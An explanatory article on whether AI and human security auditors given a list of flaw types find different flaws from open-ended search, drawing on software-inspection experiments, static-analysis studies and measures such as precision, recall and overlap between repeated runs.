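# Do AI auditors guided by a list of flaw types find different flaws from open-ended search?

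## Searching by a list of flaw types and searching freely

An audit is a search for flaws in a program or for ways in which an AI model misbehaves. The auditor may be a person, a program or a team of either. Whoever orders the audit can give the auditor a category list, which is a fixed set of flaw types to look for, or request an open-ended search, with no flaw types named in the instructions. Human reviewers have long worked both ways. The choice now comes up constantly with AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop (to read files or run programs, for example) until they judge the task done. Every agent starts from written instructions, so somebody has to decide whether to name flaw types in them.

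Take a function from an invented airline website, in simplified Python. It cancels a booking and pays the money back.

```python
def cancel(user, booking_id):
    booking = db.query("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = '" + booking_id + "'")
    require(booking.owner == user and booking.active)
    require(booking.departure - now() > hours(24))
    mark_cancelled(booking)
    refund(user, booking.full_fare)
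```

If the helper functions are sound and requests run one at a time, two flaws remain. One is SQL injection. The code puts whatever the customer types as a booking number directly into a database command, so a customer who types a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, can make the database run it. Every common list of flaw types includes SQL injection, and it ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*, 2025).

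The other flaw is in the refund. The function pays back the full fare before any discount, so a customer who used a voucher to buy a 400-euro ticket for 200 gets 400 back. The line has no coding error and is wrong only because this airline intends to refund what people paid. An airline with a more generous policy could run the same line without a flaw. O'Reilly's *Chapter 18. Business Logic Vulnerabilities* makes the general point that business rules are specific to the business. Its example is a 24-hour limit on cancelling, which the function above enforces correctly.

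A list-directed audit might start from the prompt that Semgrep, a company that sells a code scanner, used in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), which asks for all vulnerabilities of one named type and an explanation of why they are real. An agent told to look for SQL injection has a clear reason to report the query but no particular reason to think about fares. An open-ended audit would look more like the condition with the least guidance in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), where agents had to audit a software library "for defects" and got no hint about kinds. An agent given that task may report either flaw, both or neither. The example can't establish that the open search will catch the refund and the list will not, because an agent looking for SQL injection may notice the refund anyway,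 and an agent with no guidance may never look at it.

### What the lists contain

The largest public list is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weakness types, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue first appeared in 2006. According to MITRE, its compilers started from flaws already observed in real code and grouped them into classes. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). It also introduces a formal "Overlaps" relation for types that cover some of the same ground. This matters when comparing audits by type, because two auditors can label the same flaw differently.

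The OWASP Top 10 is much shorter. In *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, sorts 248 CWE types (about a quarter of the catalogue) under ten headings. SQL injection falls under Injection, in fifth place. The refund flaw is harder to place. It could go under Insecure Design, or under Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, whose description mentions "logical errors". But headings that broad give a reviewer little idea of where to look. In its entry for Insecure Design, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025*, MITRE forbids using the category to label real vulnerabilities, and in its guidance for the 2021 edition, OWASP cited Insecure Design as a reason why no tool can fully cover the Top 10. So whether a flaw is "on the list" depends partly on how broadly one reads the headings, and a claim that an audit found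 flaws outside the list is worth checking against them.

Lists of flaw types also lag behind new kinds of flaws. OWASP bases its list of ten categories partly on test results from more than 2.8 million applications, but acknowledges that examining such data is "essentially looking into the past", because testers need weeks to years to turn a new kind of weakness into a test they can run at scale. It therefore takes only eight categories from the data and lets practitioners vote on the other two.

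### Three ways to use a list

A static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, has its list of flaw types encoded as rules. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) selected the rules relevant to the CWE types they were studying from the official rule sets of two analysers, 48 from CodeQL and 59 from Semgrep. A rule for SQL injection might report every place where text from a web request reaches a database command without being cleaned first. That rule would match the query in the airline's function. But an analyser can only report flaws that its rules cover, and nobody has written a rule for this airline's refunds.

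A list can also serve as a reminder, leaving the reviewer, human or model, free to report flaws that aren't on it. Momeu and Sen gave some of their agents a list of nine hazards as a starting point for the search. The guided prompt in Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) also includes things to skip, a recommended way to investigate and descriptions of typical cases.

A list of flaw types can also be used to divide the work among prompts or agents. Semgrep's 2025 test used a separate prompt for each of six flaw types. *MulVul* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a router model to guess which broad CWE categories a piece of code might belong to, then sends the code to one specialised detector agent per category. Averaged over flaw types, the system found 29% of the flaws and 40% of its reports were correct when the router could choose only one category. With five categories, it found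 48% of the flaws, but the share of correct reports fell to 27%. A taxonomy-guided swarm extends this arrangement to many agents working in parallel, each assigned one flaw type or one combination of flaw type and location.

These uses leave the auditor very different amounts of freedom, and the wording of a prompt can remove freedom that the design seems to allow. For instance, the tuned prompt for the MulVul router includes an instruction not to infer vulnerabilities beyond the listed patterns.

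### Four questions about a list

Whether a list of flaw types helps depends on four questions: whether it raises the number of flaws an audit finds, whether it changes which kinds the audit finds, whether it changes the share of reports that are false, and whether it makes repeated audits more alike.

Even a small experiment, with three runs per condition, is enough to show that a "yes" to one of the four questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. Momeu and Sen had agents audit git2, a library in the programming language Rust, under different sets of instructions, and counted the defects that were not already public. With the list of hazards, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 17, 17 and 15. With no guidance it found 18, 0 and 14. The list did not improve the best run, but it made the runs more alike. The kinds of flaw found depended on a separate list of objectives. For example, the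 agents found no new defects in one class, functions whose documentation omits a condition for safe use, until the prompt named it. But the DeepSeek runs that had this list of objectives, and an instruction to stay within three of them, found only 7, 1 and 5 new defects. False reports left almost no room for improvement, since the model that judged the findings rated only one of 838 false across all conditions.

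### Measuring one audit and comparing two

Suppose a researcher has planted ten flaws in an application, numbered 1 to 10. The application then undergoes one list-guided audit and one open-ended audit. Each audit produces some findings, where a finding is a single report that may be true or false. Neither audit reports the same flaw more than once.

| | List-guided | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Findings filed | 8 | 10 |
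| Real flaws among them | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Precision | 6/8 = 75% | 5/10 = 50% |
| False discovery rate | 2/8 = 25% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Recall | 6/10 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% |

Precision is the share of findings that are real, and the false discovery rate is one minus precision. Recall is the share of existing flaws that the audit found. An audit can have high precision but low recall. In Semgrep's 2026 benchmark, 71% of what Claude Opus 4.8 reported under the guided prompt was real, but it found under 13% of the known flaws.

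Overlap compares two audits. It is the number of flaws that both found, divided by the number that at least one found:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here both audits found flaws 4, 5 and 6, and together they found eight, so the overlap is 3/8, or about 38%.

Recall and precision are harder to measure in practice than their formulas suggest. Recall requires knowing the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for ordinary software, though there are ways to estimate how many flaws no audit found. Precision requires deciding whether each finding is a real flaw. Li and colleagues used a benchmark of known vulnerabilities and counted other warnings about the affected files as false, though they acknowledged that some of these might be genuine flaws that nobody had recorded. This scoring is poorly suited to open-ended search because it would count any real but unlisted flaws the search found as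 errors.

In a 2025 post, Semgrep reported a "false positive rate" of 86% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, meaning that 86% of the agent's findings were false. In statistics, that is the false discovery rate, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags. If the invented application has 1,000 functions, the ten flaws are in ten of them, and the list-guided audit's two false findings point at two of the 990 sound ones, then the audit's false positive rate is 0.2% and its false discovery rate is 25%. Semgrep's post also uses "true positive rate", normally a synonym for recall, to mean precision.

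### Reruns as the baseline

In the table, the list-guided audit has higher precision and recall than the open-ended audit and finds a rather different set of flaws. Now someone repeats the list-guided audit with the same instructions, model and code. The repeat reports ten findings, of which the real ones are flaws 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Its precision and recall are both 50%, the same as for the open-ended audit. The two list-guided runs share three flaws out of eight, or 38%, which is also the overlap between the first list-guided run and the open-ended audit. The repeat overlaps more with the open-ended audit, sharing three flaws out of seven.

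The original comparison was therefore no evidence that the list changed anything. A difference between methods is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same method. If the repeat had found flaws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the two list-guided runs would have agreed on five flaws out of seven, or 71%, and the 38% agreement between the methods would have begun to suggest that the list had an effect. Even then, several runs of each method would be needed, because a single pair can agree by luck.

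Language models vary like this because they sample their output at random, one decision after another. *Agentic Security* (2026) bounds the probability that two runs follow the same path. If no single decision repeats with a probability above κ, the probability that two runs of L decisions match is at most κ^L. For κ = 0.99 and L = 500, that is under 1%. Different paths can still lead to the same flaws, so a comparison of runs should measure how much their final reports overlap.

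When the same scan is repeated, the measured overlap in findings is well short of complete. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an AI-assisted scanner on Pillow, an image library for Python. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but together the runs reported 243 different locations, only 56 of which appeared in every run. The published averages imply that two runs overlap by roughly 60%. The scanner fixed in advance which places the model would examine, so all of the variation came from the model's verdicts on the same candidates.

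Limiting the search to one flaw type apparently doesn't make results consistent by itself. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical runs on one application, all looking for the same flaw type, gave 3, 6 and 11 findings. That test used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, but *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) still found no model that gave consistent results across three repeats.

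The amount of noise also depends on the type of finding. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared five identical scans per model with a reference set of flaws from the security company Snyk's own analyser. Of the reference flaws that models found, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of the extra reports, which had no match in the reference set, only 14% appeared in all five, and half appeared in just one. Some of these extra reports may be real flaws. But one would look among them for evidence that a freer search finds different flaws, and they are also where repeated runs of the same model disagree most.

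Momeu and Sen conclude that comparisons of agents based on single runs are unreliable. More runs also produce more findings. In the Pillow experiment, a second identical run added 32 findings on average and a third added 18. Ten agents with ten flaw types will therefore probably report more than one open-ended agent even if the types contribute nothing, so a fair comparison would use ten open-ended agents.

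## Human reviewers with checklists, assigned flaw types or no guide

Software engineers debated how to direct human reviewers long before language models were used as reviewers. Michael Fagan introduced software inspection at IBM in the 1970s. In an inspection, several people read a document or a piece of code and note what they think is wrong, usually working alone at first and then meeting to agree on a joint list. Most companies either give the readers no guidance or give them all the same checklist. In the 1980s David Parnas and David Weiss objected that inspections would work better if each reader had a specific task and a method for doing it.

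*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment in which each member of a review team searched for one class of flaw. This is the closest human counterpart to a group of AI auditors guided by a list of flaw types.

### One class of fault per reader

The reviewers were 48 computer science graduate students in teams of three. They inspected two requirements specifications, documents that set out what a program must do. A 24-page specification described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam plant, and a 31-page one described a car's cruise control. The researchers searched the documents themselves and found 42 faults in the water-level specification and 26 in the cruise-control one, none of them planted. Each reviewer had two hours alone with a specification, and the team then had up to two hours to compile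 a joint list. A team's score was the share of the known faults that appeared on its list.

Every reader received a short taxonomy of eight kinds of fault. Four were omissions, such as missing functionality, and four were mistakes in what the document said, such as ambiguous information. Readers who searched freely got only this taxonomy. Checklist readers also got a list of questions drawn from industrial checklists, for example whether the requirements are mutually consistent. In the remaining teams, each reader followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one of three classes of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

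The scenarios gave readers a search procedure as well as a type of flaw to look for. For instance, the reader assigned to incorrect functions had to write down the condition under which the system may remain in each operating mode. The reader then searched for a sequence of events that would put the system into a mode while breaking that mode's condition, or into a mode it could never leave. The checklist included the question of whether all the described functions are necessary, but gave no method for answering it.

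Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported it in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a follow-up with the same main title. The paper also lists every team's score from both experiments. The scores below are averages for each method.

| Average share of known faults found by a team | Free reading | Checklist | Scenarios |
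|---|---|---|---|
| Students (16 teams, 32 inspections) | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals (6 teams, 12 inspections) | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Teams with scenarios found the most flaws among both students and professionals, and the choice of method made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The checklist did about as well as free reading among the students and significantly worse among the professionals, although the paper's summary says only that it was no more effective. Porter and Votta's headline figures, a rise from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals, compare scenarios with the other two methods combined.

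The students outscored the professionals under every method, perhaps because they were better at reading the specifications. They were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each specification used a formal tabular notation.

Scores varied widely among teams using the same method. Six student teams that read the water-level specification freely scored between 29% and 50%. With scenarios, the range was 40% to 74%. The two professional teams that used scenarios on that document scored 31% and 55%. A comparison of one team per method could therefore easily have favored free reading, and comparisons of single runs of an AI agent have the same problem. The evidence for scenarios is the average over 44 inspections.

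Even that average has weaknesses. Teams that began with scenarios had to use them for their second document too, because the researchers worried that using scenarios would affect how people read afterwards. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they can't tell whether the teams that used only scenarios were more able to begin with. Their significance test also treats two inspections by the same team as separate observations, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

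### Faults outside the assigned class

*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, summarises the student experiment. It reports that scenarios helped readers focus on the class of fault their scenario covered, such as data type errors, without making them less effective at finding other faults.

Judging by the team scores, readers must also have found a good number of faults outside their assigned scenarios. Porter and Votta applied the scenarios themselves after the experiment and concluded that more than half of the faults lay outside all three. If readers had reported only what their scenarios covered, no team could have reached 50%. The student teams with scenarios averaged 51%, and the best of them reached 74%.

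This result gives some indirect support for assigning each agent in a swarm a single flaw type. The support is indirect because the scenarios both divided the work and gave each reader a detailed procedure. No team divided the work without the procedures, for example by giving each reader a third of the ordinary checklist. The procedures alone may explain the result, in which case three readers who each followed all three scenarios might have done as well, given enough time. The experiment therefore didn't test the equivalent of an agent that is given only the name of a flaw type and told to find it.

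The experiment also had no open-ended search, because the free readers had the same taxonomy of eight fault types as everyone else and used it as a reminder. The results show that a more detailed list of questions added nothing to a short taxonomy, but they can't show how either would compare with no list at all.

The results also don't cover false reports. The readers' forms had a place to mark a report as a false positive, but the four outcomes Porter and Votta analyse all concern real faults. The detection rates would therefore look the same whether the scenarios made readers better at spotting real faults or made them report more of everything.

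When student teams met to merge their findings, they noticed 3.9% of the faults for the first time but left out 7.2% that a member had already found. For professionals the figures were 5.0% and 6.7%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reader out of a real fault, or that the reader may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. Software that merges reports from a team of AI agents can also discard real flaws, so a comparison of methods should count flaws both before and after merging.

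### Replications by other researchers

Other groups repeated the experiment with mixed results. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, cite five experiments on scenarios built around classes of fault. Three, including the two already described, found an advantage for scenarios. The other two, both with students, did not. Their experimenters suggested that the students lacked experience of the subject matter and had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of all five found a significant advantage for scenarios, but the estimate of its size was very uncertain.

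In a sixth experiment, in 1996, Cheng and Jeffery organised the scenarios around parts of the system, such as its inputs, files and outputs. On average, the free readers found more faults than the scenario readers. Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had distorted the result.

This explanation is plausible, though it deserves some suspicion because the researchers offered it after an unwelcome result. Unlike free reading, a procedure takes effort to learn, and somebody with two hours to inspect an unfamiliar document in an unfamiliar notation may spend much of that time on the procedure.

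### Dividing the work by role

Basili and colleagues developed a related method, perspective-based reading, that divides an inspection by role. One reader acts as a tester and designs tests for each requirement. Another drafts a design, as a developer would, and another writes a user's manual. Each notes where the document makes the job difficult or impossible. For example, a tester who can't tell what result a test should give has probably found an ambiguity.

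These studies compare teams in which everyone has the same list with teams in which each person has a different role. The roles are not flaw types, so the studies are less direct evidence about category lists.

Basili and colleagues tried the method on volunteers from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Teams that combined different perspectives covered the documents significantly better than teams using the usual NASA technique, which relied on a set of issues that reviewers had learned to look for. But every volunteer used the usual technique first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The researchers also simulated the teams by combining the reports of people who had worked alone.

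Laitenberger and colleagues studied 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three runs of 20. Each developer inspected one module of C code with a checklist and another with a perspective, and half of the groups used the perspective first to control for order. The modules came from Bosch's own systems and had between 375 and 915 lines. Each module's author or an experienced colleague had planted typical defects in it, and the researchers added any other real defects that the participants reported.

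The one-page checklist had 27 questions, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it. When teams reviewed by perspective, one of the two members acted as a code analyst, who worked out what each function did and compared it with the specification. The other acted as a tester, who devised test cases and traced them through the code by hand.

Teams found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the run and the method. The perspective teams did better in all three runs. The difference was significant in two of them (p = 0.007 and p = 0.02) and fell just short of the study's lenient threshold in the other (p = 0.10). Combining the runs gave p < 0.0001. The advantage was 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06 standard deviations. The study can't show whether the checklist itself helped, because it had no group without guidance. Bosch would have had to pay for another round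 of inspections to include one.

The scores of perspective teams also varied less than those of checklist teams, which Laitenberger and colleagues attribute to more prescriptive instructions that left less to the individual. Momeu and Sen similarly found that a list of hazards made an AI agent's runs more alike. Across the six modules, perspective teams found 62 of the 65 defects between them. Laitenberger and colleagues saw no pattern in the three missed defects, but three would hardly be enough to show one. They don't report how many defects the checklist teams found between them, so the study doesn't show whether the two methods found different defects or perspective teams just found more of the same ones.

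A smaller study found a larger gap. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, gave 18 practitioners design documents for two systems, mostly diagrams in a standard notation called UML. They worked in teams of three, and when using perspectives, one member read as a designer, one as an implementer and one as a tester. The teams found 58% of the defects on average with perspectives and 43% with a checklist (p = 0.025). Including both reading and meeting time, they took 56 minutes per defect with perspectives and 132 with the checklist. There were only six teams, however, so one or two unusual ones could have changed these averages a lot.

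### The Osaka result

In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues also used UML diagrams but got the opposite result for teams. At Osaka University, 59 undergraduates inspected the design of either a seminar booking system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. Individual readers averaged 69% with a perspective and 70% with a checklist.

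Despite the similar percentages, a checklist reader almost certainly found about twice as many defects as a perspective reader. Checklist readers examined every diagram, while each perspective reader saw only the diagrams relevant to one role. Checklist readers took 63 minutes on average, at about 6 minutes per defect, or roughly ten defects each. Perspective readers took 51 minutes, at about 10 minutes per defect, or roughly five each. Out of 15 defects, ten is close to 70%, but five is only 33%. The reported percentages fit these times only if the score for perspective readers is a share of the defects in the diagrams they saw.

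The researchers then combined individual reports into simulated three-person teams in every possible way. Checklist teams did better in 98% of the comparisons for the seminar system and in nearly all of those for the hospital system. These percentages are much weaker evidence than they may appear, because the billions of comparisons all reuse reports from the same 59 students.

The checklist teams probably had an advantage because more of their readers examined some of the diagrams. Seven of the 15 defects were in activity diagrams, which only the "user" examined in a perspective team, or in component diagrams, which only the "implementer" examined. In a checklist team, all three readers examined both kinds of diagram. If each reader notices 70% of the defects in a diagram, and readers' misses are independent, three readers together find 97%. The perspectives would have had to make each reader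 far better to compensate, and the individual scores suggest that they made no difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The Osaka study restricted where people could look, while the scenarios of Porter and colleagues and the perspectives at Bosch restricted what they concentrated on. A student with the data-type scenario still had the whole specification and could report an unrelated fault on any page. At Bosch, both the analyst and the tester worked through every function in the module. This difference seems to be the best explanation for the conflicting results, and it also applies to swarms. An agent assigned one flaw type is free to notice something else elsewhere only if it is given the whole program rather than one file.

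Training is another possible explanation. Bosch's developers took a two-and-a-half-day course that explained each method separately and included an exercise for each. Porter and colleagues' students heard two 75-minute lectures and did a practice inspection. The Osaka students had a week's familiarity with the system they were inspecting, but the explanation of the experiment, including the method, took about 20 minutes, and most of them had never inspected software before. The two student experiments that failed to confirm the benefit of fault-class scenarios also fit this pattern if their experimenters were right about the burden of learning. It is unclear whether the pattern carries over to AI agents. A language model needs no practice session to follow a procedure, but a long procedure still takes up part of its attention and budget.

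The results may also depend on who ran the studies. Oliver Laitenberger was an author of all three studies that favour perspectives, and had helped to develop the method. The favourable evidence therefore comes from fewer independent groups than the number of papers suggests, though this doesn't make the Bosch result wrong. The Osaka group had no such stake in the method. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also cite a 2002 comparison by Wohlin and others, which pooled 21 data sets from requirements inspections and 10 from code inspections and found that checklists did better than both free reading and perspectives.

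### A checklist against no checklist

The simplest comparison, between readers with a checklist and readers without one, has received less attention. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) asked 20 final-year students at the University of Ibadan to inspect a 156-line Java program with 18 planted errors. Only ten had a checklist on the screen. Unlike Porter and Votta, they report false positives and time as well as the errors found. The averages below come from the students' individual results.

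| Average per reader | Free reading | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 8.2 of 18 (46%) | 6.0 of 18 (33%) |
| False positives | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Precision, all readers combined | 73% | 67% |
| Minutes spent | 59 | 42 |

Akinola and Osofisan conclude that errors found, time spent and false positives did not differ significantly. The result for errors found seems inconsistent with their own data, because an ordinary t-test on the 20 individual scores gives p of about 0.005 in favour of free reading. They also grouped the readers into nominal teams of various sizes, which may explain why their tests gave a different result.

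Readers without a checklist found more errors because they kept going for longer. Both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour, so the result doesn't show that the checklist made people worse at spotting them. Perhaps readers with a checklist stopped once they had answered its questions, while the others had no obvious stopping point. AI agents also decide for themselves when a task is done, so a list could shorten their search in the same way. Researchers who compare prompts without recording how long each agent worked would mistake this for a difference in skill. The two groups made nearly the same number of false reports, so this small experiment gives no sign that a checklist makes reviewers more careful about what they report.

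*Less Is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of a checklist from the effect of being told what kind of problem matters. In an online experiment, 150 participants reviewed a code change that contained vulnerabilities. Some received ordinary review instructions, and others received instructions to focus on security. Some of the security group also received a security checklist, which was either general or tailored to the code change and its vulnerabilities.

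Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of finding a vulnerability eightfold. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant further gain, even though the tailored one pointed reviewers towards the flaws that were present. A larger experiment might detect a modest benefit from the checklists, but it would probably be small compared with the effect of asking reviewers to focus on security.

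Suppose one agent in a study of AI prompts is told to "review this code" and another is given a list of ten vulnerability types. If the second agent finds more vulnerabilities, the list may have helped only by indicating that security matters. The fair comparison is with an agent told to look for vulnerabilities of any kind. The reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to focus on security were searching in this open-ended way, and they did about as well as the reviewers with lists.

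### How dividing the work could help

Porter and colleagues theorized that readers with identical, general duties tend to find the same faults and leave the same gaps. Scenarios would give each reader a distinct duty, which should reduce overlap and help the team cover more of the document.

Laitenberger and colleagues examined the part of this theory about overlap, using a simple probability model. Suppose there are two readers and two equally large classes of flaw. A reader with a checklist finds any given flaw with probability P. A specialist finds flaws in the assigned class with a higher probability, P_high, and other flaws with a lower one, P_low. If readers miss flaws independently, the specialists find more than the checklist readers whenever

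(1 − P_high)(1 − P_low) < (1 − P)²

since each side is the probability that both readers miss a flaw. With P = 0.5, three sets of values that Laitenberger and colleagues used in simulations give quite different outcomes.

| | Found by at least one reader | Found by both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Two checklist readers, P = 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Specialists, P_high = 0.8, P_low = 0.46 | 89% | 37% |
| Specialists, P_high = 0.8, P_low = 0.12 | 82% | 10% |
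| Specialists, P_high = 0.6, P_low = 0.1 | 64% | 6% |

The specialists who find the most flaws also duplicate each other's work the most, and those who duplicate the least find fewer flaws than the checklist readers. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that dividing the work has succeeded, because overlap is also low when everyone ignores most of the flaws. Dividing the work succeeds only if the gain in flaws found inside the assigned class outweighs the loss outside it.

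The loss matters more as the team grows. If we extend the model with P_high = 0.8 and P_low = 0.12 to three classes, with one specialist each, every flaw has one reader who is good at finding it and two who are poor at it. The team finds 85% of the flaws, while three checklist readers find 88%, so specialising no longer has an advantage. With ten readers and ten classes, the specialists find 94% and the checklist readers 99.9%. But if specialists are as good as anyone else outside their class, they find more flaws than checklist readers at any team size. This is why the students' performance on faults outside their scenarios is so important, and why an instruction to report nothing outside the assigned type could make a large swarm miss more flaws.

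But the model leaves out the strongest argument for dividing the work, which is that real reviewers share blind spots. It assumes that a checklist reader is equally likely to find every flaw, and that readers miss flaws independently of one another. If half of the flaws in a program are of a kind that no general reader would think to look for, a team of general readers will never find more than half, however large it is. A specialist told to look for those flaws might find them at once. Copies of a single language model probably share more blind spots than people do, so the argument may apply more strongly to them.

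The human experiments test this only indirectly. Porter and colleagues showed that reviewers find more faults when given distinct duties combined with detailed procedures, and Braz and colleagues showed that attention to security has a large effect even without a list. Neither result establishes that general readers miss the same flaws, or that specialists find them. A study would need to track individual flaws and check whether several general readers searching the same material still miss the ones specialists find.

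## Static analysers and human testers on the same software

Security researchers have run static analysers on a program, had people attack the same program, and compared the individual flaws each method found. A static analyser is the strictest form of search guided by a list of flaw types, because it can report only what its rules describe.

### How a rule finds a flaw

Under many security rules, a static analyser looks for a path through the code from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an outsider controls its input. The analyser parses the code into a tree, marks the sources and sinks named in its rules, and follows the outside data, called "tainted" data, from one variable to the next. It reports a flaw if tainted data can reach a sink without passing through a sanitiser, a function that makes the data harmless.

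In the airline's cancellation function, `booking_id` is the source and `db.query` is the sink, with no sanitiser between them. The excessive refund involves no such path from source to sink, because the fare comes from the airline's own records and the function is meant to pay refunds.

A rule of this kind consists of lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. If no rule names an operation as a sink, the analyser can follow tainted data to it and report nothing. If a sanitiser is missing from the list, the analyser warns about safe code, and a sanitiser listed by mistake can hide a real flaw. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for programs built around language models. The scanner gives findings a confidence score and suppresses any that score below 0.30. In code that a model can call as a tool, the score starts at 0.90. If the code checks the input's data type, the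 scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers it to 0.18 and suppresses the finding. But an input confirmed to be text can still contain a malicious command.

The analyser also needs a model of what ordinary code does to data. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example from a Java test suite, in which `param` is text from a web request:

```java
valuesList.add("safe");
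valuesList.add(param);
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
```

The program then puts `bar` into a database command. After the removal, the list holds `param` at position 0 and "moresafe" at position 1, so `bar` is always "moresafe" and an attacker can't control it. CodeQL still reports SQL injection because it tracks that tainted text went into the list but not which item came out. If the last line fetched position 0, the warning would be correct.

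Static analysers also miss flaws when their model of the code is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' scanner doesn't follow data from one function into another, so it can lose track of a dangerous value that a helper function returns.

These errors can leave one rule reliable and make another nearly useless on the same program. Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, ran the analyser Fortify 360 on OpenEMR, an open-source system for patient records. Fortify gave 996 warnings about SQL injection, of which 984 were correct. It also gave 3,309 warnings about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, but only 171 of those were correct. Most of the others were wrong because OpenEMR checked the input in a way the analyser did not recognise.

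### Real flaws that analysers miss

A weak random number is harmless in a screen animation but serious in a password reset link, so a rule that matches only the call to the random number generator can't separate flaws from harmless uses. In Tolven eCHR, another system for patient records, Fortify's checks for weak cryptography or randomness gave Austin 111 warnings, all of them false.

Other analysers err in the opposite direction, by missing flaws. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three collections of vulnerable or risky code. Neither analyser reported anything in 654 of them. A language model then proposed flaws in those 654 samples, and an agent tried to exploit each flaw in an isolated environment. The agent fully or partly succeeded in 95 samples, about one in seven. It often confirmed flaws such as weak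 random number generators (CWE-338) and password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916).

One in seven is not the analysers' miss rate, because nobody established how many of the 654 files contained a flaw. The researchers also set aside every file with a warning, even if the warning concerned something harmless and the analysers had missed a real flaw in the same file. The same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, proposed the flaws and tested them, and it had to match every suspicion to a definition in MITRE's catalogue. The experiment therefore shows that a model using a longer list can find flaws outside two sets of rules, but it did not test searching without a list.

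Qadir et al. (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing of Web applications*, scanned 75 real web applications with nine free tools. The tools reported no flaws in eight of the 25 types on MITRE's 2023 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The counts come directly from the tools' reports, so it is unclear whether the applications had no such flaws or the tools missed them.

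### Health record systems tested in four ways

Austin used four methods on both OpenEMR and Tolven: the static analyser, automated attacks on the running application, manual attacks that followed a written test plan, and manual attacks by free exploration. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, later applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. The two manual methods come closest to comparing lists with open-ended search, because in both a person tests a running program and the main difference is the guidance.

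| Real flaws found (share of warnings that were false) | OpenEMR | Tolven eCHR | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 1,321 (74%) | 50 (98%) | 823 (2%) |
| Automated attacks | 710 (3%) | 22 (41%) | 23 (77%) |
| Planned manual tests | 63 | 37 | 37 |
| Exploratory manual tests | 12 | 0 | 185 |

The share of static analysis warnings that were false fell from 74% or more to 2%, probably for several reasons. Elder and colleagues used newer analysers and ignored warnings that the tools marked as insignificant. They also counted a warning as correct if the weakness could lead to a breach, even if there was no known way to exploit it. They rated only 142 of the 823 flaws found by static analysis as more severe, compared with 165 of the 185 found by exploratory testers.

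The methods found almost entirely different flaws. Static analysis found 1,371 flaws in the two systems Austin studied. Of these, exploratory testing also found five, automated attacks five and planned tests six. In OpenMRS, static analysis found 823 flaws, and the other methods found only one of them, which concerned error pages that revealed information about the system. A follow-up by Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system, PatientOS, and again found that the sets of flaws were "largely orthogonal".

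Some of this separation may come from how flaws are counted. In OpenEMR, the attack tool found 214 SQL injection flaws, and Austin matched none of them to the 984 from static analysis. This is surprising, because OpenEMR sends all its database queries through one function with inadequate checks. An attack tool reports a web request and an analyser reports a line of code, so two reports may describe the same flaw without looking alike. Elder and colleagues counted warnings as one flaw when they knew a single fix would remove them all, which reduced 787 correct warnings from attack tools to 23 flaws.

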